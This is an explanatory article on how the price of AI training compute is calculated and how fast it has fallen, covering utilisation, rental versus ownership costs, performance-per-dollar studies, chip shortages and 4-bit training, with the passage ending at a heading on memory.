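# The Falling Price of AI Training Compute and the Effect of Chip Shortages on Training Budgets

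## What a unit of training compute is and how its price is worked out

The price of AI training compute is what a developer pays for the arithmetic that turns data into a working AI model. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. For the largest models this takes more than 10²⁵ additions and multiplications. Developers run these operations on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, which they buy or rent by the hour. The price of a single operation has fallen for decades because each generation of chips does more work per dollar. But in 2023, and again from late 2025, chip production could not keep up with demand, rental prices rose, and some customers could not find chips at any price.

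### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. FLOP and FLOP/s are related in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour, but people often confuse them because many publications write "FLOPS" for both.

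*Training compute thresholds*, a report prepared for the EU's AI Act, describes two ways to estimate the number of operations in a training run. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and the speed each achieved. The parameter-based method multiplies the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, it is trained on, and then by six, because each parameter needs about six operations per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model uses one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more operations to calculate the corrections.

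The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Attention makes up 22% of the operations per token in the 8-billion-parameter model of *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) omits it because it came to roughly 2%.

### Peak speed and number precision

A chip's peak speed is the rate its manufacturer specifies under ideal conditions, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but numbers less precise. NVIDIA (2022) announced a peak of about 60 trillion FLOP/s with ordinary 32-bit numbers for the H100, the 2022 chip usually used as the reference for prices. On circuits built for multiplying matrices, the peak was 1,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

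NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit work, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a feature that speeds up the arithmetic when certain numbers in the model are zero, and that the value halves without it. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the right figure is 989 trillion, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using the advertised figure doubles the apparent FLOP per dollar.

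Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles peak speed, but *LLMQ* (2025), a study of low-precision training on consumer GPUs, found that it sped up the training of sufficiently large models by only about 50%. Some of the work stays in 16-bit form, and converting between formats takes time. One solution is to use the 16-bit peak as the reference for every format, as *Format-Aware Fusion* does for 4-bit training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, instead multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits, so an H100 gets the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

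### Utilisation

No training run keeps its chips at peak speed for long, because data has to arrive from memory, chips have to exchange results, and a failure in one machine can halt the rest. Utilisation, which engineers call model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it as the model's observed FLOP/s divided by the combined peak of all the chips. Developers normally count only the operations that the model itself requires, so recalculating intermediate results that were discarded to save memory keeps the chips busy without raising utilisation.

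*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40% and lists 57% for a small model on eight chips. The share tends to fall on larger clusters, where communication takes up more of the time. Reported values vary a good deal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56% of the dense peak. *Beam* reports only 21% on the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, and 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts.

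Forty per cent is therefore only a sensible middle value. Any such percentage also has to be multiplied by the same peak speed it was measured against. *Deep Ignorance* gives a second figure of 70%, measured against the fastest matrix arithmetic that engineers have achieved on an H100, and multiplying that 70% by the official peak would overstate the work done.

### The owner's price

A chip bought for one training run remains useful afterwards, so charging its whole price to that run would exaggerate the cost. Amortisation spreads the purchase price over the hardware's working life and charges each use its part. For an owner, the calculation is:

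FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of working life ÷ total cost

If an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s runs at 40% utilisation for four years, or about 126 million seconds, it performs about 5 × 10²² useful operations. At a price of $30,000, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses the same price and speed to get roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. That figure covers one year at full peak speed, and multiplying it by a four-year working life and 40% utilisation gives the number above. Most published charts show price-performance instead, which is peak speed divided by purchase price and does not account for working life or utilisation.

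The result is proportional to the assumed four-year life, so a six-year life would give 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for depreciating their chips over six years, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. By March 2026, however, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, which supports the longer life, at least while chips remain scarce.

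Dividing the price evenly over the years is also a simplification, because hardware loses value fastest when it is new. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that chips lose value at the rate newer chips improve, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. Under their method, a training run costs more on new chips than on the same chips a year later.

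### The renter's price

A renter has no working life to estimate. The cloud provider quotes dollars per chip per hour, and an hour has 3,600 seconds:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price

SemiAnalysis put a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, with the same speed and utilisation as before, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a little over a third of what it buys an owner.

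Rental prices depend on the contract. On-demand customers pay a posted rate and can leave at any time, while the largest AI developers negotiate contracts of four or five years for whole clusters. In the same month, SemiAnalysis's index of spot prices, which apply to short-term rentals, was $2.82 for the H100. Cottier and colleagues asked several providers for quotes and found that actual prices could be well below the public list, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment even where the developer probably committed for less time.

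### What accounts for the gap

Most of the difference between the owner's and the renter's costs arises because the $30,000 covers only the chip. The chip also needs a server, with processors, memory and internal links, and the servers need a network. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip price by 1.64 to include the server and by a further 1.23 to include the network, which brings the H100 to about $60,500.

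| Basis | Dollars per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, chip only | 0.86 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Owner, with server and network | 1.73 | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Renter, one-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |

Electricity adds relatively little to the price. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If it averages 75% of that, cooling and power distribution add 25%, and electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip uses about seven cents' worth an hour, and the rest of the server somewhat less. That leaves around 50 cents of the rental price for the building, maintenance, staff, interest on loans, hours when nobody rents the chip, and the provider's profit.

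This split is rough. The server factor is an average from three earlier Nvidia chips, and one cost breakdown of an H100 server implies about 1.4 instead of 1.64. The example also compares a 2023 purchase price with a 2026 rental price, although Epoch AI estimates that the H100 had dropped to $26,000 by 2025. Both corrections would lower the owner's cost and widen the gap between it and the rental price. The provider's share also varies over time. In October 2025 the same one-year contract cost $1.70, slightly less than the hardware cost in the table.

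### From price to training budget

Once the price is known, the compute that a developer can afford follows from an identity:

training compute = money spent × FLOP per dollar

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). On the assumptions above, that much compute takes 6.9 million H100-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. Renting the chips at $2.35 per hour each would cost about $16 million. A company that owned them would attribute about $12 million in hardware costs to the run, but would first have had to spend about $605 million on the cluster. "The cost of training" can refer to either of the owner's figures, although the second is about fifty times the first.

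Forecasters use FLOP per dollar to convert spending forecasts into compute forecasts. They need this conversion because companies and investors announce plans in dollars, while research on AI performance relates a model's capabilities to compute. The conversion assumes that chips are available, but in March 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September. *GATE* models limited supply as a gradual rise in cost. A small buyer pays a roughly constant price per unit, but when worldwide investment in compute grows quickly, frictions in the chip supply chain raise the cost of each additional unit.

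### Growth rates and real dollars

Affordable compute equals spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so the yearly growth factors of the two also multiply. If spending doubles in a year and FLOP per dollar rises by 33%, affordable compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.33, or about 2.7. Adding the percentages would give a factor of only 2.33, and the error compounds every year.

Studies often report a doubling time instead of a yearly rate. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of one divided by the doubling time in years. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price Performance*, for example, found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.46 years among GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The growth factor is therefore 2 to the power of 1/2.46, which is 1.33, or growth of 33% a year. Some papers use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and in those units the same trend is 0.122 a year. The price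 per FLOP is the inverse of FLOP per dollar, so on this trend it falls by 25% a year, not 33%.

FLOP per dollar follows the same trend as chip price-performance only if utilisation, working life and the ratio of other costs to the chip price stay the same. If chips offer twice the peak speed per dollar but software uses a smaller share of that speed, the developer's FLOP per dollar less than doubles.

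The last adjustment is for inflation. Nominal dollars are the sums people pay, and real or constant dollars restate them at the prices of one chosen year. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 2024 dollars, peak 32-bit speed and purchase prices without running costs. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. Company budgets are nominal, so the nominal rate applies to them. Using the constant-dollar rate with a nominal budget would overstate affordable compute by nearly 3% after one year and about 15% after five.

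## How fast the price per FLOP has fallen

Published estimates of the annual growth in computing performance per dollar range from about 15% to almost 80%. Because this growth compounds, a dollar buys four times as much computing after a decade at 15% a year, and 54 times as much at 49%, the latest estimate for AI chips. Nearly all the estimates measure price-performance, not the performance a training run gets from a chip.

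### Long-run estimates

Economists and computer scientists measured the falling price of computing long before anyone trained large AI models, and Epoch AI collected several of their results in 2022. William Nordhaus found in 2001 that the number of instructions per second a dollar could buy had doubled every 1.6 years, or grown 54% a year. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the doubling time at 1.7 years for instructions and 2.3 years for floating-point operations.

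AI Impacts (2017), a research project on the future of AI, reported that FLOP/s per dollar had risen tenfold about every eight years over the previous 75 years, and tenfold every four years over the last 25. Graphics chips (GPUs), by then the cheapest source of computing, were improving much more slowly. Their launch prices and peak 32-bit speeds, taken mostly from Wikipedia, implied a tenfold gain in FLOP/s per dollar every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts also used old copies of a list of the 50 best-value GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking website. It tracked the value near the top of each list because the very best entries were erratic. That value doubled every 3.7 years, equivalent to a tenfold gain every 12 years, or 21% a year.

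The apparent slowdown from 78% to 21% a year may be partly due to the data. The long-run trends use slightly different measures, and AI Impacts found no slowing between 2011 and 2017 within its own datasets. A Wikipedia price list in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* also implies that prices fell tenfold about every four years, and every 3.2 years since 1997. But the list's 2015 price was less than a tenth of the then-current prices AI Impacts had found. Raising that price tenfold changes the 3.2 years to 3.8.

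*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the price per operation had not fallen since 2017. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per rental dollar than the V100 of 2017. But the report also found that Nvidia's newest processors trained models two to three times as fast as those of 2017 by using less precise numbers. The A100 cost 19% more per hour than the V100 on Google's cloud, so if that speed-up applies to it, a dollar bought 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training.

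### GPUs released from 2006 to 2021

Early estimates for GPUs disagreed widely. The Median Group, a research organisation, found in 2018 that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, while Asya Bergal estimated in 2019 that it doubled every 4.4 years. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to resolve the disagreement with a larger dataset. They merged the Median Group's list of 223 GPUs with another of 413, removed the duplicates, and dropped all GPUs from before 2006, because those chips predated general-purpose computing on GPUs and their speeds were hard to check. That left 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

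Across the whole dataset, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72 years). Raw speed doubled every 2.31 years, so the typical price of a GPU rose by only about 2% a year, and buyers got nearly all of the extra speed as more FLOP/s per dollar.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a doubling time of 2.07 years, or 40% growth a year, for the 26 GPUs in their dataset that researchers had used to train well-known AI models. The interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years is too wide to distinguish this from the overall trend, and they suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories buying better GPUs over time.

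Performance per dollar grew more slowly among the study's 57 "top" GPUs, doubling every 2.95 years, or 26% a year. "Top" means the best value on sale in a given month, not the fastest chip. AI Impacts also looked for the cheapest computing available, and 26% is the upper end of its range. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible, and recommended about 2.5.

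### Nvidia's data-centre chips

Epoch AI's later work, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), gave a similar rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have since argued, in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, that this rate is too low for the chips that AI developers use. They collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025.

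The peak 16-bit speed of these chips grew by 62.3% a year, but their launch prices rose by 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 40.8%. At 32 bits, raw speed grew by 51.4% a year and speed per dollar by 31.3%. With sparsity, speed per dollar would have grown by 49.7% a year at 16 bits and 39.6% at 32 bits. Estimates of what a training budget buys should use the per-dollar growth rates rather than those for raw speed.

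The speed of each year's fastest chip grew more quickly, by 68.7% a year at 16-bit precision, but its price rose by 22.7% a year. Speed per dollar therefore grew by about 38% a year, slightly less than for the range as a whole.

The prices are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia does not normally publish a retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs, and release year explains only about half of the variation in those prices.

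Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI at 16 bits comes from how each group treats Tensor Cores, the circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI fits separate trends to ordinary and tensor arithmetic, while Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them, arguing that the two kinds of circuit compete for space on the same chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips, and that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit tensor arithmetic gave a further tenfold gain. A combined trend includes that gain, which separate trends leave out. Spread evenly over 18 years, it adds about 14% a year.

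The combined trend is closer to what developers experienced, because they did switch to tensor arithmetic, but it is riskier to use for forecasting, because a developer can make that switch only once.

### Weighting chips by spending

All of these studies count each chip model once, however many units the manufacturer sold. Epoch AI took a different approach in 2026 and measured what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter Q, the formula is:

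performance per dollar(Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

The sums run over the chips on sale, and unitsᵢ is the number of chip i sold in that quarter. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits. The numerator is therefore all the computing power sold in the quarter, and the denominator is all the money spent on it, adjusted to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. Their ratio is the average computing power per dollar, with each chip weighted by its share of spending.

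The index covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For companies that sell their chips, Epoch AI estimated prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of known orders. Google and Amazon mainly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch AI used the estimated cost of having their chips made.

Performance per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), equivalent to doubling every 1.7 years.

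Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, because most spending went to one product line, Nvidia's H100 and H200. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Blackwell chips took 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60% by the second quarter of 2025 and 79% by the end of that year.

The index can therefore rise even when no chip improves. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 line and $7.7 billion on the GB200, a Blackwell product with almost twice the performance per dollar. A year later, they spent $0.6 billion on the H100 line and $15.5 billion on the GB200. Performance per dollar across the two products rose by 53%, nearly all of it because buyers had moved to the GB200.

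### Testing the 49%

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49% a year as the current rate. But its data end in December 2025, just as the second shortage was taking hold, and cover only one major change of chip generation. The confidence interval reflects how much the trend depends on individual quarters and doesn't show whether the next generation will offer as large an improvement as Blackwell did.

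The timing of the gains also inflates the fitted growth rate. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because most of the rise came between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The index rose by only about 2.5% in the final quarter, since most buyers had already switched to Blackwell.

A longer comparison seems to support 49%. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a later Blackwell product, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year. However, the calculation uses a performance figure for the GB300 that is roughly 200 times the P100's, which appears to depend on 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the fastest Nvidia chips in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data reach 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, about 120 times the P100's 19 trillion.

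A chip's TPP is normally the same in every number format, but the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its 4-bit peak as about 3.1 times its 8-bit peak, so its TPP is more than 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8. Developers who train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers don't get that extra speed. Scoring the GB300 at its 8-bit peak lowers the index's fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% and makes the GB300 slightly worse value than the GB200.

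The treatment of Google's and Amazon's chips makes less difference to the trend. The index prices these chips at manufacturing cost, and an outside buyer would probably pay more, so it probably overstates their performance per dollar. In the index, Google's TPU v6e, for example, has about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average purchase in late 2025. The low prices for in-house chips raise the index by about a tenth at the end of 2025 but don't change its growth rate much. A trend fitted only to the five Nvidia product lines that Epoch AI lists separately shows growth of 48%.

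Shortages are a more serious problem. The index lowers the H100 price each year but uses a single fixed price for every other chip, so it would miss any premium that buyers paid for Blackwell chips in a tight market. A 20% premium in the last quarter of 2025 would have reduced that quarter's performance per dollar by 14%, but would have lowered the fitted growth rate only from 49% to 46%. The long-run growth rate can therefore stay high even when developers buying chips in a particular quarter get less for their money. The data would also omit customers who could not obtain chips at all.

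The index also leaves out servers and networks. If the cost of a complete system had risen by 10% relative to the cost of its chips over the period, growth would be about 44% instead of 49%.

Finally, the index measures new purchases. A company that trains a model in 2026 may still use many chips from 2023 and 2024, and some of the chips it bought in late 2025 may not yet have a building or a power connection. The computing power per dollar of its whole fleet therefore rises later than the index does.

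### Why the estimates differ

The table gives all the estimates in the same units. The right-hand column converts growth in performance per dollar into the equivalent fall in price. Brackets show confidence intervals where the studies report them.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in performance per dollar, per year | Fall in price, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Ordinary processors, instructions | 54% | 35% |
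| Sandberg and Bostrom | Ordinary processors, FLOP/s | 35% | 26% |
| AI Impacts | 75-year trend to 2017 | 33% | 25% |
| AI Impacts | 25-year trend to 2017 | 78% | 44% |
| AI Impacts | Best-value GPUs to 2017, peak 32-bit speed | 15–26% | 13–21% |
| AI Impacts | Best-value GPUs to 2017, Passmark benchmark | 21% | 17% |
| Median Group | GPUs, 32-bit | 59% | 37% |
| Bergal | GPUs, 32-bit | 17% | 15% |
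| Lohn and Musser | Computing in general, decade to about 2021 | 15–26% | 13–21% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, 32-bit | 33% (29–36%) | 25% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 26 GPUs used for machine learning | 40% (25–57%) | 28% |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 57 best-value GPUs | 26% (22–31%) | 21% |
| Rahman | AI chips | about 30% | 23% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, 32-bit | 31% | 24% |
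| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 29% |
| Epoch AI, spending-weighted | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | 49% (36–66%) | 33% |
| Epoch AI, spending-weighted | The same index to mid-2024 | 6% | 6% |

The choice of chips affects the estimated rate less than one might expect. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu studied a broad range of GPUs whose prices hardly rose, while Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only data-centre chips, which improved in speed much faster but also became more expensive. At 32-bit precision, the two studies found that performance per dollar grew by 33% and 31% a year, respectively. Martin Baily and colleagues, whose results Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise, covered GPUs of every class and reported that the price of computing fell by 24% a year, which would mean 32% annual growth in performance per dollar. But they also reported that speeds rose by 23% a year and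 prices fell by 1%, which implies growth of only 24%.

Number precision is the largest source of difference among the recent studies. A reasonable estimate is around 30% a year if the format stays at 32 bits, about 40% if the move to 16-bit tensor arithmetic is included, and nearly 50% if sparsity or 4-bit arithmetic is also counted. One version of "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, claims a thousandfold gain from 2016 to 2024, or 138% a year, by comparing a 16-bit chip with a 4-bit chip using sparsity. The change of format and the sparsity account for a factor of eight in that gain. The law also ignores price, so it is unsuitable for estimating what a budget will buy.

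Weighting chips by spending changes both the measured rate of improvement and its timing. A study that counts each chip model once records an improvement when the manufacturer releases the chip, even if few customers can get one for another year. The spending-weighted index records the improvement when customers buy the chip in volume. It also includes poor-value chips that people buy for other reasons. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits on sales to China, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar but made up 10% of spending in late 2024.

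Adjusting for inflation changes the estimates by a few percentage points. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal prices, so at 2.5% inflation their 41% growth rate would be about 44% in constant dollars. Our World in Data adjusts with the consumer price index because no comprehensive price index exists for AI goods and services. The consumer index reflects what else the money could have bought, not how much AI equipment it buys. Epoch AI has also used an industry price index, in a comparison that includes one-eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server. An industry index can rise faster or slower than consumer prices, so the "real" growth rate for the same chips can depend on the index used.

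The source of the prices matters most when chips are scarce. Most of the GPU studies use launch prices, which miss both later discounts and shortage premiums. According to Lohn and Musser, excess demand was already pushing GPU prices to two or three times retail in 2021. Paying three times the list price cancels out almost four years of progress at 33% a year, but a dataset of launch prices would not include the increase.

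## Why newer chips do more computing per dollar

The price of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has risen over the years, but their speed has risen faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such gains partly to denser transistors and partly to chip designs specialised for AI. Specialisation has contributed far more than denser transistors over the past decade.

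Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the gains in chip speed by cause at a US National Academies workshop. His slides, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), cover inference, or running a trained model. Peak speed rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100 and 20,000 trillion on the B200, a Blackwell chip. Dally gives two values for some of the factors behind this rise. The product of all the factors equals the H100's gain with the smaller values and comes close to the B200's with the larger ones.

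| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Larger total die area | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

Training gains less than this, because it doesn't normally use sparsity and seldom uses 4-bit numbers.

### Transistors and matrix units

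A new manufacturing process makes transistors smaller, so the same area of silicon holds more of them and each switches with less energy. If the silicon costs the same, each operation costs less. A generation ago, engineers could rely mainly on chips getting smaller and faster, according to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law*. But in *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*, Tyson reports Dally's claim that the move from the 28-nanometre process to the 5-nanometre one made chips only 2.5 times as fast. Over a decade, that is less than 10% a year.

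This division probably understates the importance of transistors. Matrix units and low-precision circuits also take up space on the chip, and an older process would have left less room for them.

Matrix units save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can multiply, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an old 45-nanometre process, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, plus the same 30 for overhead. If it performs 64 multiply-adds, as the first Tensor Cores did, the total energy per multiply-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2.

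Lower energy use makes computing cheaper mainly by letting a chip do more work before it overheats. It saves little on electricity, which costs an H100's owner only about seven cents an hour. According to Dally, inference chips became 5,000 times as fast and 1,250 times as energy-efficient in twelve years, which implies that their power draw only quadrupled. Without the efficiency gains, nobody could have powered or cooled chips that fast.

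### Larger chips and multiple dies

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The equipment that prints the circuits can cover only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's dies had nearly reached that limit. For Blackwell, Nvidia therefore joined two dies in one package with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, so that software can treat them as one GPU.

More silicon makes a chip faster but also more expensive to manufacture, so it doesn't necessarily provide more computing per dollar. Combining dies saves some money because they share a package and a place in the server. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect, but this doesn't help Blackwell much because both of its dies are as large as possible. Nvidia limits the damage from defects by including spare circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 design has 18,432 ordinary 32-bit cores,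 but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on.

The GB200's performance per dollar depends heavily on what Nvidia charges. According to Dally's slides, its GPUs have 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, but they have two dies to the H100's one, so the gain per die is 25%. In Epoch AI's index, the GB200 offers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar at 2025 prices. These figures imply that Nvidia charged about 40% more for two dies than for one, so most of the improvement per dollar came from the lower price per die. A manufacturer with a high profit margin can make such a price cut without a matching fall in its costs, or choose not to when demand is strong.

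### Why fewer bits mean more operations

A number stored in fewer bits takes up less memory and needs a smaller circuit to multiply it. The circuit's size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, but advertised speeds usually only double when the number of bits halves. Slides hosted by the Association for Computing Machinery list the A100's peak at 156 trillion operations per second for its 32-bit matrix format, 312 trillion at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 and 1,248 trillion at 4.

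Multiplying each of the A100's speeds by the number of bits in its format gives 4,992. Epoch AI's index uses this product so that introducing a shorter format doesn't count as a hardware improvement. The measure, called Total Processing Performance, comes from US export controls, which use it to apply a single limit to chips with different formats. The A100 is just above the limit of 4,800 that the controls have used since 2022.

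A developer who successfully switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets more training from the same chip, but the adjustment excludes this gain from the index.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Several of these changes together produced the gain in performance per dollar between the P100 and the GB300. Epoch AI calculates that gain as 37-fold, even though the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications that can be used to separate the effect of precision. The table compares the GB300's GPU, the B300, with the P100 at 16 bits.

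| Measure of the newer chip | Speed relative to P100 | Speed per dollar relative to P100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 118 | 22 |
| 8-bit operations | 237 | 43 |
| 4-bit operations | 737 | 134 |
| Epoch AI's measure, adjusted for bits | about 200 | 37 |

At equal precision, a dollar buys about 22 times as much speed as it did nine years earlier. This growth of 41% a year is in line with the long-run 16-bit trend. The remaining factor of about 1.7 in Epoch AI's 37-fold figure comes from the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, which the adjustment for bits only partly removes. The 22-fold gain applies to developers who train with 16-bit numbers, while those who can use 8-bit numbers throughout might gain up to 43-fold.

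Matrix units explain a large part of the gain that remains when the number format is held at 16 bits. Dally's chart shows peak 16-bit speed rising from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 125 trillion on the V100, the first Nvidia chip with matrix units (Tensor Cores). Later generations raised it another 18-fold through larger matrix units, better manufacturing and a second die. The specifications don't show how much each contributed, because Nvidia usually changed them all at once.

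### When lower precision saves money in training

In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that stretches or shrinks these values to fit the data, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. The rounding errors are still large, and they can accumulate over many thousands of training steps.

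Nvidia's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit numbers on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained with 8-bit numbers. It did slightly worse at coding. Its loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and about 1.5% higher towards the end.

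But only part of the work used 4-bit numbers. Nvidia kept 16% of the main matrix layers in a 16-bit format, left attention at higher precision, and stored the master copy of the parameters in 32 bits. When all the main matrix layers used 4-bit numbers, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped improving and the run failed.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) found that better methods reduced the errors from 4-bit training but did not remove the need for higher-precision layers. The researchers trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on up to one trillion tokens. With every layer in 4-bit form, the smaller model diverged after about 300 billion tokens, even with their best method. With the last 15% of layers in 16-bit form, both models trained successfully, but their final loss was higher than with 16-bit training, by about 1.2% for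 the smaller model and 0.8% for the larger one.

These results show that 4-bit training can work at moderate scale. They don't show how much money it saves, because neither study reports a reduction in running time. On paper, 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. The saving on a whole training run depends on how much of its time goes to the operations that speed up:

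overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unaffected + share affected ÷ speed-up of that part)

*LLMQ* reports a 50% speed gain from 8-bit training over 16-bit training, which would follow if two-thirds of the 16-bit training time went to multiplications that became twice as fast. If the same share applies to 4-bit training and 15% of those multiplications stay at 16 bits, training would be about 1.7 times as fast as at 16 bits on the GB200 and 1.9 times as fast on the GB300. Many developers already use 8-bit training, and compared with that, the gains would be only 16% on the GB200 and 26% on the GB300, although peak speed doubles on the first chip and triples on the second.

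The higher loss could cancel some or all of this gain. If doubling the training compute lowered the loss by 3%, for example, closing a gap of 0.8% would take about 20% more compute, which would cancel the whole 16%. Switching to 16-bit numbers near the end of training narrows the gap but makes the arithmetic slower for that part of the run.

Lower precision saves money when large matrix multiplications take up most of the running time, the chip supports the format directly, and the model reaches the same quality without much extra training. The last condition is expensive to check. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens of training, and some of the weaker methods looked better at first.

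### Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic

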